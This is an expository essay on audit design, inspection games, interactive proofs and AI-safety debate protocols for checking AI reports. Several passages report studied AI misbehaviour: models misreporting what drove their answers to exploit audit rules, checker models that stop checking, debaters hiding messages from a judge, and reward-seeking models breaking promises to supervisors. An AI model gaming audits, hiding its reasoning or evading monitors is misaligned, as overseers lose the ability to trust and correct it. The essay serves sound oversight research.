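The saving from random audits depends on commitment to the audit plan. If the entrepreneur is honest, an investor who receives a bad-year report knows that an audit will find nothing and would prefer not to pay for it. When both sides can renegotiate after the report, on terms that every type of entrepreneur would accept, fixed audits become optimal again. Menichini and Simmons credit this result to Stefan Krasa and Anne Villamil.

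Outside information can also replace the random draw. In Menichini and Simmons's model, the investor can buy an imperfect signal of the project's prospects, such as a credit rating. If the signal costs something and the project is worth funding whatever the signal turns out to be, the investor should buy it only after signing the contract. The investor should then audit reports of a bad year if the rating was good, but not if the rating was bad. The audits follow a fixed rule, but the investor may still do best to decide at random whether to buy the rating.

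### Who chooses the evidence?

In the loan example, an audit settles the question, but often the overseer can examine only part of a claim. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, describe a judge and a suspect whose arrest rests on two testimonies. The judge wants to release the suspect only if the testimonies contradict each other, but has time to investigate just one witness. The suspect's lawyer knows what both witnesses said and wants the suspect released either way.

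Suppose each of two witnesses named one of ten possible times, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The judge can ask the lawyer to state both times, toss a coin to choose which witness to check, and release the suspect if the stated times differ and the lawyer was right about that witness. If the actual times differ, the lawyer tells the truth and the suspect goes free. If they match, the lawyer has to misstate one of them to win the suspect's release, and the judge catches the lie half the time. Ten of the 100 combinations match, so the judge makes an average of five mistakes per 100 cases.

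The best fixed rule makes nine mistakes. For example, the judge could release the suspect whenever the lawyer can point to a witness who named a time other than one o'clock. This frees every suspect whose witnesses disagree, but it wrongly frees nine of the ten whose witnesses agree. A fixed rule does worse than a coin flip because the lawyer can work out which witness the judge will investigate and say anything about the other. When a coin decides, a lie about either witness may be caught, so the judge learns more than the single investigation reveals.

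For problems with two facts, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the overseer needs no randomness beyond a fair coin. They also show that the overseer can follow such a rule without committing to it in advance, because one of the reporter's best strategies leaves the overseer with no better response. However, the lawyer still lies whenever the testimonies match, because being caught is no worse for the lawyer than admitting the match. The rule reduces wrong decisions, but an overseer that wants honest reports would need to add a penalty.

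Random checks do not always help, even when the overseer chooses what to check. Suppose an employer wants to hire a candidate whose scores in two previous jobs add up to at least 1. Each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer can contact only one of the previous employers. The best rule is to hire anyone who can point to a score of at least 2/3. This rule is wrong one time in six, while checking one of the two claimed scores at random is wrong one time in four. A single high score is good evidence about the total, whereas a single testimony is no evidence about whether two testimonies agree. Random checks do help when the overseer wants to know whether at least two of three yes-or-no facts are favorable. If the reporter names two facts and the overseer tosses a coin to decide which to check, the expected number of mistakes across the eight possible cases is 1.5,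 compared with 2 under the best fixed rule.

The result changes if the reporter chooses which evidence to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, prove that some fixed rule is then always optimal, apart from technicalities when there are infinitely many possible situations. Suppose the overseer accepts a certain piece of evidence 40% of the time. If acceptance is right in most of the situations where the reporter would show that evidence, the overseer makes fewer mistakes by accepting it more often, and if acceptance is wrong in most of them, by never accepting it. Repeating this adjustment for every piece of evidence removes all chance from the rule without adding mistakes at any step.

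A fixed rule may still need to be selective about which evidence it accepts. In another of their examples, each of five facts has an even chance of supporting the reporter, who can show two of the supporting facts. The overseer wants to agree only if at least three facts support the reporter. It is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases if it accepts any two supporting facts, but in only 5 if the two must be next to each other on the list.

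In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) had people play both versions of the game. One player knew two numbers between 1 and 9 and wanted a second player to accept, while the second player wanted to accept only if the numbers added up to at least 11. The informed players usually exaggerated the lower number, although some admitted that they should be rejected. The deciding players earned about the same whether they or the informed players chose which number to reveal, and in both versions they earned less than they would have with the best rule. That rule is to accept if the revealed number is 7 or more. It involves no coin toss, so the experiment does not show how well people use one when they need it.

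### Scheduled inspections and surprise inspections

An overseer that inspects the same party repeatedly must also choose when to inspect. An announced inspection encourages a restaurant to clean its kitchen the day before and relax the day after. A surprise inspection gives the restaurant a reason to keep its kitchen clean every day, but may come so soon after the last one that the inspector learns nothing new.

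*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies this trade-off with a model of a firm whose quality changes over time and depends on its effort. The firm profits from a good reputation, and a regulator pays for inspections that reveal the firm's current quality. If the regulator cares only about motivating the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same chance each day however long ago the last inspection was. If it mainly wants information and the firm needs little encouragement, it should inspect on a fixed schedule. US aviation rules, for instance, require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

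When both aims matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a set period. When the period ends, it inspects a certain fraction of firms immediately and the others at random times. The model leaves out fines, and Varas and colleagues expect that other sources of motivation would favor scheduled inspections. An overseer that only wants to estimate how often an AI system's reports are wrong could likewise test it on a schedule, as long as the system doesn't behave differently when it expects a test.

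Random checks can also fail because they are spread too thinly. In the inspection game, the reporter is honest only if the chance of a check is at least 20%. If an overseer with five checks spreads them evenly over 100 reports, each report has a 5% chance of being checked, which deters nobody. The overseer could instead name 24 reports in advance and draw all five checks from them. Each would then have just over a 20% chance of being checked, so those 24 reports would be honest and the other 76 would be lies. Varas and colleagues cite Edward Lazear's related finding that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. The best policy in this example combines the two, since everyone knows which 76 reports are safe, but the checks among the other 24 are random.

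### When important claims attract more checks

An overseer that aims its checks at the claims that matter most can encourage a language model to hide the reasons for its answers, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*.

One question described an engineering interview in which Helen did badly on the math problems and John did well, and asked who was good at math. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, answered John. It rated the candidates' behavior as very important to its answer and their identity and qualifications as having zero importance. But its answer changed when the researchers changed the candidates' identities, and stayed the same when they changed the behavior. An overseer who checks only the factors that a model calls important would miss that the answer depended on identity.

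In the audit game that Zhang and colleagues analyze, a model answers a question and then rates each factor's influence on the answer from 0 to 1. A factor's true influence is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The overseer checks a factor by replacing it several times and recording how often the answer changes. For each checked factor, the model's score falls by the squared difference between the rating and the observed frequency. Unchecked factors do not affect the score, and the best possible score is zero.

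Suppose two factors each change the answer half the time, and the overseer can check only one of them, using three replacements. The answer can't change in exactly half of three trials, so even an honest rating of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. Under proportional auditing, the chance that a factor is checked is proportional to its rating. An honest model therefore loses 0.083 on average, while a model that falsely rates both factors zero is never checked and loses nothing.

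If the overseer tosses a coin to decide which factor to check, the honest model still loses 0.083, but the model that rates both factors zero now loses 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333. Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty is the only best policy under a report-independent audit, in which every factor has some chance of being checked and the report cannot change that chance. They also consider keeping proportional audits and adding a bonus for each factor checked, but this gives the model a reason to claim that irrelevant factors had influence, to collect more bonuses.

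When an overseer has fewer checks than factors, only a random draw can give every factor a chance of being checked. An overseer that has two checks for five factors and follows a fixed list will never check three of them. A counting argument shows that letting the report determine which factors to check does not solve the problem. Suppose the model rates each of the five factors on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 1, and any combination of ratings could be the truth. If two combinations differ only in the rating of the third factor, and the overseer would leave that factor unchecked after either report, honesty cannot be strictly best in both cases, for the same reason that a decision market cannot guarantee honest forecasts about an investment it never tests.

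So among eleven reports that differ only in the third rating, at most one can leave the third factor unchecked. The same applies to each of the other four factors, so at most 5/11 of all reports can leave at least one factor unchecked. But an overseer with only two checks leaves three factors unchecked after every report. Therefore, no fixed rule for choosing checks can make honesty strictly best for every possible truth.

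### How much of the checking must ignore the report?

For an overseer that doesn't want to choose all its checks at random, Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving a small part of the budget, called the floor, for checks that ignore the report, and aiming the rest at the factors the model rates highly. They prove that a large enough floor makes honesty better for the model than rating everything zero. The size needed depends on the factors. In the example with two factors, a model that rates both zero faces only the checks in the floor. If the floor is a share *a* of the budget, that model loses 0.333 × *a* and an honest model loses 0.083, so the floor has to exceed 25%. When factors nearly always change the answer, an honest rating has little error, so a much smaller floor is enough.

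The theorem compares honesty only with rating everything zero, so it does not rule out smaller distortions. The overseer could rule them out with a floor of any size by dividing each factor's score by its chance of being checked, as in a decision market, but rare checks would again carry very large scores. With a 10% floor, one check and two factors, a factor rated zero has a 5% chance of being checked, so the overseer would have to multiply its score by 20.

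Zhang and colleagues tested the audit rules on a simulated agent that searches for the report with the highest expected score. They used 4,000 sets of measured influences, from five language models answering 200 questions on each of four benchmarks. Under report-independent audits, the agent reported 100% of factors truthfully. With a 10% floor, it reported about 98% truthfully with each of three scoring formulas. Under proportional audits, it reported 63.1% truthfully and rated the rest zero.

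The 63.1% rate of truthful ratings under proportional audits is weak evidence that the agent was honest. Rating every factor zero already earns the best possible score under these audits, and zero is the correct rating for every factor that had no influence. When the researchers added the bonus, the agent exaggerated the same share of factors, 63.1%. This suggests that under proportional audits the agent was truthful only about factors that had no influence, and hid the influence of all the others.

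The researchers also tested the five language models themselves, three from Qwen and two from DeepSeek. They told each model to maximize its expected reward by choosing from a menu of reports that included the truth, zero for everything and high ratings for everything. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly rated everything zero under proportional audits and told the truth under report-independent ones. When the models saw only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truth much less often, and their choices depended much less on the rule.

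The first result is weak evidence that models exploit audit rules, because a model only had to pick the largest number on the menu. In a different test, the models wrote their own ratings over many rounds and saw their scores. Proportional audits led them to hide more factors, and this was clearer when the two strongest models played 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. The models also made errors that no audit rule would fix. One model named a single paragraph as the source of its answer when removing any of ten paragraphs would have changed that answer, which looks more like a mistake about what influenced the answer than a lie.

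### Training the checker together with the reporter

In these audits, the overseer follows whatever rule it announced. But if the checker is itself an AI system in training, its behavior will also depend on its rewards. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. The solver gains from giving a persuasive but wrong answer. In the paper, "incentive" means only that training makes a behavior more likely, not that the system thinks about its reward.

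Their game has the same structure as the inspection game, and its only equilibrium is again a mixture:

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

chance of an audit = solver's gain from a bad answer / solver's loss when caught.

With the earlier numbers, the auditor gains 10 from catching a bad answer, loses 1 on every audit and never raises a false alarm, so 90% of answers are good. The solver gains 1 from a bad answer and loses 5 if caught, so the auditor checks 20% of the time. Under these formulas, a harsher penalty for the solver again reduces auditing without improving the answers.

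Agarwal and colleagues point out that training may never settle at this equilibrium. As the solver improves, the auditor has less reason to check, and as the auditor checks less, the solver has less reason to be careful. They therefore change the rewards during training, using a controller that chooses among eight sets of rewards, measures how well the solver and auditor perform under each choice, and gradually favors the sets that have worked best.

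Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small and by now old model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote a test meant to expose a bug, or declined. With adaptive rewards, wrong programs, all of which they counted as hallucinations, fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses on new problems. The rate stayed near 60% in three comparison runs. Two of these trained both systems with fixed rewards, and the third trained only the solver. The rate with adaptive rewards was 52% lower than in the best comparison run.

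Adaptive rewards produced this improvement, not randomness alone. In every run, the models generated their responses partly at random, and the overseer never chose at random which answers to check. The controller used chance when choosing rewards, but to find out which ones worked, not to make them unpredictable to the solver. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference could also be luck.

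Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When forced to attempt every problem, the trained solver failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems, so it mostly declined problems it would have gotten wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, its rate of wrong programs was 56.75%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it solved fewer problems than that version because it declined so many.

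### Why a checker who finds nothing stops looking

In one of the runs with fixed rewards, the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little reason to keep checking. However, nearly 60% of the solver's responses to new problems were still wrong at the end of that run, so a shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation. The rewards also made silence safe, because the auditor earned 0.05 for staying silent about a correct program, lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong one, and lost 2 for writing an invalid test.

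A checker can lose its motivation even with better rewards. Suppose the effort of a check is equivalent to losing 1 unit of reward, and the checker earns 50 units for each error it finds. If 1% of reports are wrong, a check earns 0.5 units on average, so the checker does better to approve everything without looking. Checks earn less as reporters behave better. Marinovic and Szydlowski describe how this loss of motivation can last a long time when a monitor is unsure of its own ability. A monitor that finds nothing becomes discouraged, and the other party can then manipulate at low risk.

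When all the work is honest, "success" is always the right verdict, and a checker can give it without looking. Researchers who work on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain and check, call this the Verifier's Dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that if checking takes any effort and honest work always passes, no payment scheme can have an equilibrium in which the reporter is certain to be honest and the checker is certain to check. The problem is most serious where checking takes a lot of effort, such as when a checker must repeat part of a long computation.

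The overseer can restore the incentive by planting errors. If it secretly puts errors into another 4% of the reports in the example, 5% of the reports are wrong and a check earns 2.5 on average, which is more than it costs. The planted errors stay in place however honest the reporters become. The overseer also has to charge for false alarms, or a checker could earn an average of 2.5 per report by flagging every one. A charge of 5 for each false alarm reduces that average to 2.5 − 0.95 × 5 = −2.25. Planting errors works only if the checker can't tell where they are, so the overseer has to place them unpredictably and make them look like real ones.

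An overseer with a trusted but expensive judge can instead test the auditor on real reports. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending the judge every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest. The random answers are chosen after the auditor has decided, and neither the solver nor the auditor sees which ones were chosen. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, the overseer can penalize both systems. The overseer can also use the judge's findings to estimate how many errors get through. But if the judge checks only 5% of the unflagged answers, each one represents 20, which makes the estimate noisy. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested this protocol experimentally.

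Planted errors and a trusted judge both require someone who knows the right answer. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) works out when a contract can hold a monitor responsible even though its observations are private and take effort to make. Another approach is to compare people or systems that do the same work. In a model by Bohren and Kravitz, a firm monitors its workers by sometimes hiring others to repeat some of their tasks. It also groups tasks and pays for a group only if all the work in it is satisfactory. If a worker does ten tasks for a wage of 1 each and the firm has one of them, chosen at random, repeated, careless work on a single task has a 10% chance of costing the worker all ten wages. The average loss is 1, the same as if the firm had checked every task and withheld the wage for the bad one.

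Paying checkers only for agreeing with each other has a weakness when errors are rare, because checkers who approve everything without looking will always agree and be paid for doing nothing. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine comparison between checkers with planted items. The overseer knows how often it plants them, and it sets the payments so that a checker who doesn't look can't expect to earn anything if the other checkers are honest. An honest checker expects to earn at least the cost of checking, even if cheating is so rare that nobody can estimate its rate.

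This guarantee holds only in equilibrium, so it depends on most of the other checkers being honest. Zhao and colleagues choose the payments to tolerate a limited amount of collusion and a limited number of malicious checkers. This dependence is a particular concern when an overseer uses several copies of one AI system as checkers, because the copies may miss the same errors or all stop looking at once. Random audits similarly depend on what the reporter expects. A reporter may still decide that a lie is worth the risk if it thinks the overseer secretly picks its targets or will skip the checks to save money.

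## Does a weak checker need coin tosses to get the truth from a stronger system?

Sometimes the reporter can see or compute things that the overseer cannot. Suppose a color-blind overseer holds two balls that look identical to it, and the reporter claims that one is red and the other green. The overseer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the colors differ, the reporter can always tell. If both balls are red, the reporter can only guess, so the overseer has a one-half chance of catching the lie in each round. A liar has a 1/2²⁰ chance of passing 20 rounds, or about one in a million.

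Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof, an idea that two groups of researchers introduced independently in 1985. In an interactive proof, an honest reporter can convince the overseer of a true claim, but any reporter, however powerful, has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

### What coins add to a conversation

If the overseer swapped the balls in a pattern the reporter knew, the reporter could answer every question correctly even if both balls were red. The same problem arises in any conversation with a predictable overseer. The reporter knows the first question and can work out how each later question will depend on the answers so far, so it can write out the whole exchange beforehand. The overseer then only has to check that it would have asked those questions and accepted those answers, so the conversation lets it verify nothing that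 it couldn't verify from a written proof.

A fixed overseer can therefore verify exactly the problems in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a reasonably short proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. An overseer that tosses coins can verify everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

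PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. If they turned out to be the same, an overseer could verify just as much without tossing coins.

A small counting problem shows how coin tosses help. Suppose the overseer wants to know how many combinations of x and y, each 0 or 1, make "x or y" true. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 for those combinations and 0 for the other, so summing it over all four combinations gives the count. The overseer first asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable. The honest answer is x + 1, which equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3.

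A reporter who falsely claims that the total is 0 needs a formula whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0, such as 2x − 1. The overseer picks a value for x, which doesn't have to be 0 or 1, and asks the reporter to justify the formula's value there. At x = 2 the true formula and the false one both equal 3, so the reporter can be honest from then on and the overseer will never find the lie. At any other value the formulas differ, and the reporter has to defend another false claim, this time with one fewer variable. When no variables remain, the overseer does the last calculation itself.

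An overseer that always picked 2 would accept this lie. If it draws x at random from a million values, it misses the lie at this step one time in a million, because two different straight lines cross at most once. A problem with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations but takes only 100 such steps. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method for counting, and Adi Shamir extended it to all of PSPACE. The reporter must not be able to predict x, but the overseer can announce each value as soon as the reporter has sent its formula for that step.

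### Paying for the right answer

An interactive proof has to work even against a reporter who will do anything to deceive. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) assume instead that the reporter wants the highest expected reward, which allows much shorter exchanges.

Suppose 20 switches control a lamp through complicated wiring, and the overseer wants to know how many of the 1,048,576 settings turn the lamp on. The reporter states a number. The overseer then sets the switches at random, looks at the lamp, and rewards the reporter with a quadratic score, treating the stated number divided by 1,048,576 as the forecast probability that the lamp would be on. Only the correct count gives the highest expected score. This takes just one message and one test, but the test doesn't tell the overseer whether the count was right. The overseer has to trust that the reporter can do the count and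 wants the reward.

Azar and Micali prove that random rewards let a weak overseer solve strictly more problems than fixed rewards do, unless a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is false. With a fixed reward, the reporter's best answer is whatever maximizes a formula that the overseer can compute quickly, which limits the overseer to optimization problems closely related to NP. Most researchers believe, though, that coin tosses don't extend the range of problems that ordinary single-message proofs can handle. Rational proofs, which reward the reporter, have an advantage over ordinary interactive proofs only when the exchange is short, because with many rounds both handle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

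The penalty for a slight lie can be extremely small. On the scale that Azar and Micali use, where rewards run from 0 to 2, misstating the proportion of settings by d lowers the average reward by 2d². An answer that is off by 100,000 settings lowers it by about 0.018, and an answer that is off by one lowers it by 2/4²⁰, or about two trillionths. The earlier limit on penalties for small lies applies here too, so no other bounded score based on a single test can do better across the whole range. Yet if the overseer wants to know whether more than half the settings turn the lamp on, and exactly half do, overstating the number by one reverses the conclusion.

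With several questions in a row, the reporter might accept a small loss on the first answer to steer the overseer toward questions with higher rewards. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later rewards until their total is less than the smallest possible loss on the current answer. For problems the size of the lamp, the reward for each question would be about a trillionth of the reward for the one before.

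Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, object that a service provider may not care about losing a fraction of a cent. They design protocols with a utility gap of u, meaning that any wrong yes-or-no answer costs the reporter more than 1/u of the budget. With a budget of $100 and a gap of 4, a wrong answer costs more than $25. Stronger penalties restrict which problems the overseer can handle. With a gap of u, a one-message protocol whose overseer uses very little memory and randomness can handle exactly the problems that a fast computer could solve by asking roughly u questions in NP, all at once. These problems still include many practical optimization problems.

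Some of these protocols can work without assuming that the reporter wants money. Instead of paying, the overseer runs a lottery, accepting the claim with a probability equal to the payment it would have made. If the expected payments for "yes" and "no" cases are far enough apart, the overseer can distinguish the cases by repeating the lottery. The result is an ordinary interactive proof, which also works against a malicious reporter.

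### Forecasts too large to score

Randomness can also reduce the computation needed to score a forecast. Suppose two parties compete in 50 provinces, and the overseer wants a probability for each of the 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 quadrillion) possible combinations of winners. A reporter could submit a short program that gives the probability of any combination, but the quadratic score requires summing the squares of all 2⁵⁰ probabilities. The logarithmic score needs only the probability of the actual result, but it has no lower limit, so the reporter might owe the overseer an enormous sum.

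Azar and Micali (2012), in *The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules*, prove that a fixed score that is strictly proper and never negative has to look up more than a quarter of the probabilities, or about 280 trillion in this example. With fewer lookups, there would always be three outcomes for which each one's score doesn't depend on the probabilities of the other two. If a forecast allowed only those three outcomes, its score would depend only on the probability it gave to the outcome that happened. An older theorem shows that the only strictly proper score of this kind is the logarithmic score, up to rescaling, and that score can fall without limit, so it would sometimes be negative.

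A randomized score needs two lookups. The overseer picks one of the N possible outcomes at random and pays

(2/N) × (probability of the actual outcome) − (probability of the random outcome)² + 1.

On average, this reward equals the quadratic score divided by N, plus a constant. The reward is never negative, and honesty is strictly best. But dividing by N also weakens the incentive. In the election example, even the worst possible lie lowers the reporter's average reward by less than two quadrillionths.

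The overseer can avoid this loss if it can draw an outcome at random using the reporter's forecast probabilities. The reward is then twice the reported probability of the actual outcome, minus the reported probability of the drawn one, plus 1. On average, this equals the quadratic score at full strength, and it still takes two lookups. Both randomized rules also require the reported probabilities to add up to 1, since a reporter might otherwise gain by doubling them all.

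### An opponent instead of a coin

A weak checker can use a second reporter instead of coin tosses. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who picks the winner.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,024. The answer is 172, but a debater, Alice, claims 173. The judge asks her for the number in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong too. If she says 97 for the lower half and 76 for the upper, her opponent Bob points to the upper half, which has only 75. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After ten splits she is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 1,023 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 1,023 by 3.

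The judge follows a fixed rule throughout, and Bob leads the judge to the error because he knows where it is. Without Bob, a judge who always followed the same path through the halves would miss any error that Alice put elsewhere, and a judge who chose halves at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error if there were only one.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fixed, fast judge for which perfect play between two opposed debaters gives the right answer. So a judge hearing two debaters can solve these problems without coin tosses, while an overseer hearing a single reporter must be unpredictable to solve them all, as far as anyone knows. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the argument ends in something the judge can check. A debate can't settle how a coin landed,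 for example, if nobody ever reveals the coin. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in debates with human judges is an empirical question.

Coin tosses would not save such a judge much reading either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the calculation has about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose and three more to check it. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, a judge that tosses no coins has to read at least log₂ n bits, and a randomized judge at least log₂ n − 3. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

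### When the debated process is itself random

The fixed judge has trouble judging processes that involve chance. Suppose Alice and Bob debate the result of a weather simulation with some random variation in every step. Alice can choose variations that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely storm. Bob then can't point to any single false step. Irving and colleagues noted this problem and left it open.

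Doubly efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, solves it for some processes by taking the choice away from Alice. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the protocol, in which each step has two possible results, 0 and 1:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step gives 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
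3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the step gives 1. Otherwise it gives 0.
4. Bob can object to Alice's probability. The judge then estimates it by sampling that one step many times and decides who is right.

If either debater draws its number honestly, the combined number is random, so neither can control the outcome alone. The protocol is called doubly efficient because both the debaters and the judge need only a reasonable amount of computing power. If a claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 2/3 against any opponent. The proof assumes that a constant K limits how much small errors in the probabilities of individual steps can change the final probability. The debaters must also write out the entire argument, not just the disputed branch.

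The number of samples the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the debate, but it is large. With K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million. That many samples would be manageable if the disputed step were a fast program, but not if each sample were a human judgment.

Holland and colleagues show that a debater can also exploit the judge's tolerance for sampling error. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can shift each probability slightly to suggest this. Honest estimates vary too, so Bob has no grounds to object to a small enough shift, and the verdict on the bridge stays correct. If she shifts the probability by Δ at each of T steps, the information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge could work out the whole hidden message.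 The proof assumes that no step is nearly certain to go one way.

With K = 1, a shift of up to 1/2,400 is safe for Alice, so she would need millions of steps to convey much. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift. With a window of at least 256 steps, this exposes even the largest shift that was safe before. If Alice uses that shift, she wins at most one time in 150, compared with at least three times in five if she doesn't shift her estimates. The judge has to sample more, and the check covers only this way of sending a message.

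### When neither debater can find the error

Bob has an advantage over a coin only if he knows where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number has factors, but neither can find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which, so he will probably pick a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

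Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, changes Bob's task to assigning probabilities to Alice's subclaims (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*). Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little.

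The protocol calculates rewards by using trusted randomness to draw a truth value for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities, then checking what those values imply for the larger claim. The draw seems to be a convenience, because later moves don't depend on the drawn values. With three subclaims, the overseer could instead average the reward over all eight combinations of truth values.

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do is stable because a few flawed studies would not reverse it. The theorem also shows that an honest Bob can avoid losing to any dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable, using at most a limited multiple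 of her computation. To be safe, the protocol therefore rejects some correct but unstable arguments. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how the original theorem defined stability.

The guarantees weaken quickly as arguments become more complex. Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims per step, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures its sensitivity. In the drug example ρ is 4, so with five levels the guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, while the reward in the final round can be as high as 1.

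### When no reporter is on the overseer's side

Debate relies on at least one debater arguing for the truth. Using a lone reporter and an unpredictable overseer instead would remove this assumption, but the method behind the PSPACE result needs a formula for every step of the calculation. The overseer has no such formula for steps that depend on human judgment. Debate avoids this problem because the judge only has to ask the human about the disputed step. With a lone reporter, efficient checking is impossible in general when the calculation can use a black box such as human judgment.

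*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers only robust calculations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgments are wrong. The reporter records an answer for every judgment and proves that the result follows from them. The overseer then checks a few randomly chosen answers against the real human or database.

Suppose a calculation uses a million judgments and tolerates errors in 5% of them. A false result then requires more than 50,000 wrong answers, so 90 random checks have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. An overseer with a fixed list would have to check 950,000 answers to be certain of finding one, because the reporter could put all its errors among the unchecked answers.

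The AI system might still change its recorded answers to suit the questions. Existing methods prevent this with cryptography, which rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues question whether relying on these assumptions is wise while AI is bringing them under increasing scrutiny. Their overseer instead saves the AI system's state just after it has computed its record and restores that state before each question, so the system answers each question without knowing the others.

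They prove that a reporter with unlimited computing power can pass off a false result with probability at most 1/3, and repetition can reduce that probability. The honest reporter's work grows only in proportion to the size of the calculation. In an experiment with up to 67 million calls to a simple image classifier, the overseer needed a median of about 76 checks to bring the chance of error below one in a trillion. Checking took the overseer less time than doing the whole calculation itself only above about seven million calls, and for the largest calculations the reporter took about 60 times as long as a direct calculation. The guarantee fails if the reporter can store notes anywhere that the overseer doesn't rewind.

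## Do the theorems apply to an AI system whose preferences are unknown?

The word "reward" has two meanings in work on AI. In training, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change the system. In an offer, it is something the overseer promises to a system that already has preferences, in return for the truth. The theorem that no fixed payment can elicit a probability is about offers, because it assumes a reporter that values each possible payment by its own utility function and picks the report it likes best.

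### Reward as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The system doesn't need to want a high score, or even to represent that scores exist. The usual algorithms push the system toward the behavior with the highest average score. Suppose a developer uses the quadratic score to train a system on events that happen 80% of the time. Reports of 0.8 earn the highest average score, so training favors them whatever the system's attitude to risk. Replacing the score with a lottery that has the same average would push the system in the same direction, but with more noise.

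Friedl and colleagues point out another difference between mechanism design, the field that studies auctions, and AI training. Mechanism design takes an agent's utility function as given and arranges one situation so that the agent benefits from being honest. The auctioneer then has to hand over the object. A developer instead wants training to make the system stay honest later, when nobody rewards its answers, as is usually the case when someone asks a chatbot a question.

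The two situations are harder to separate if a system learns to think about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a system reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

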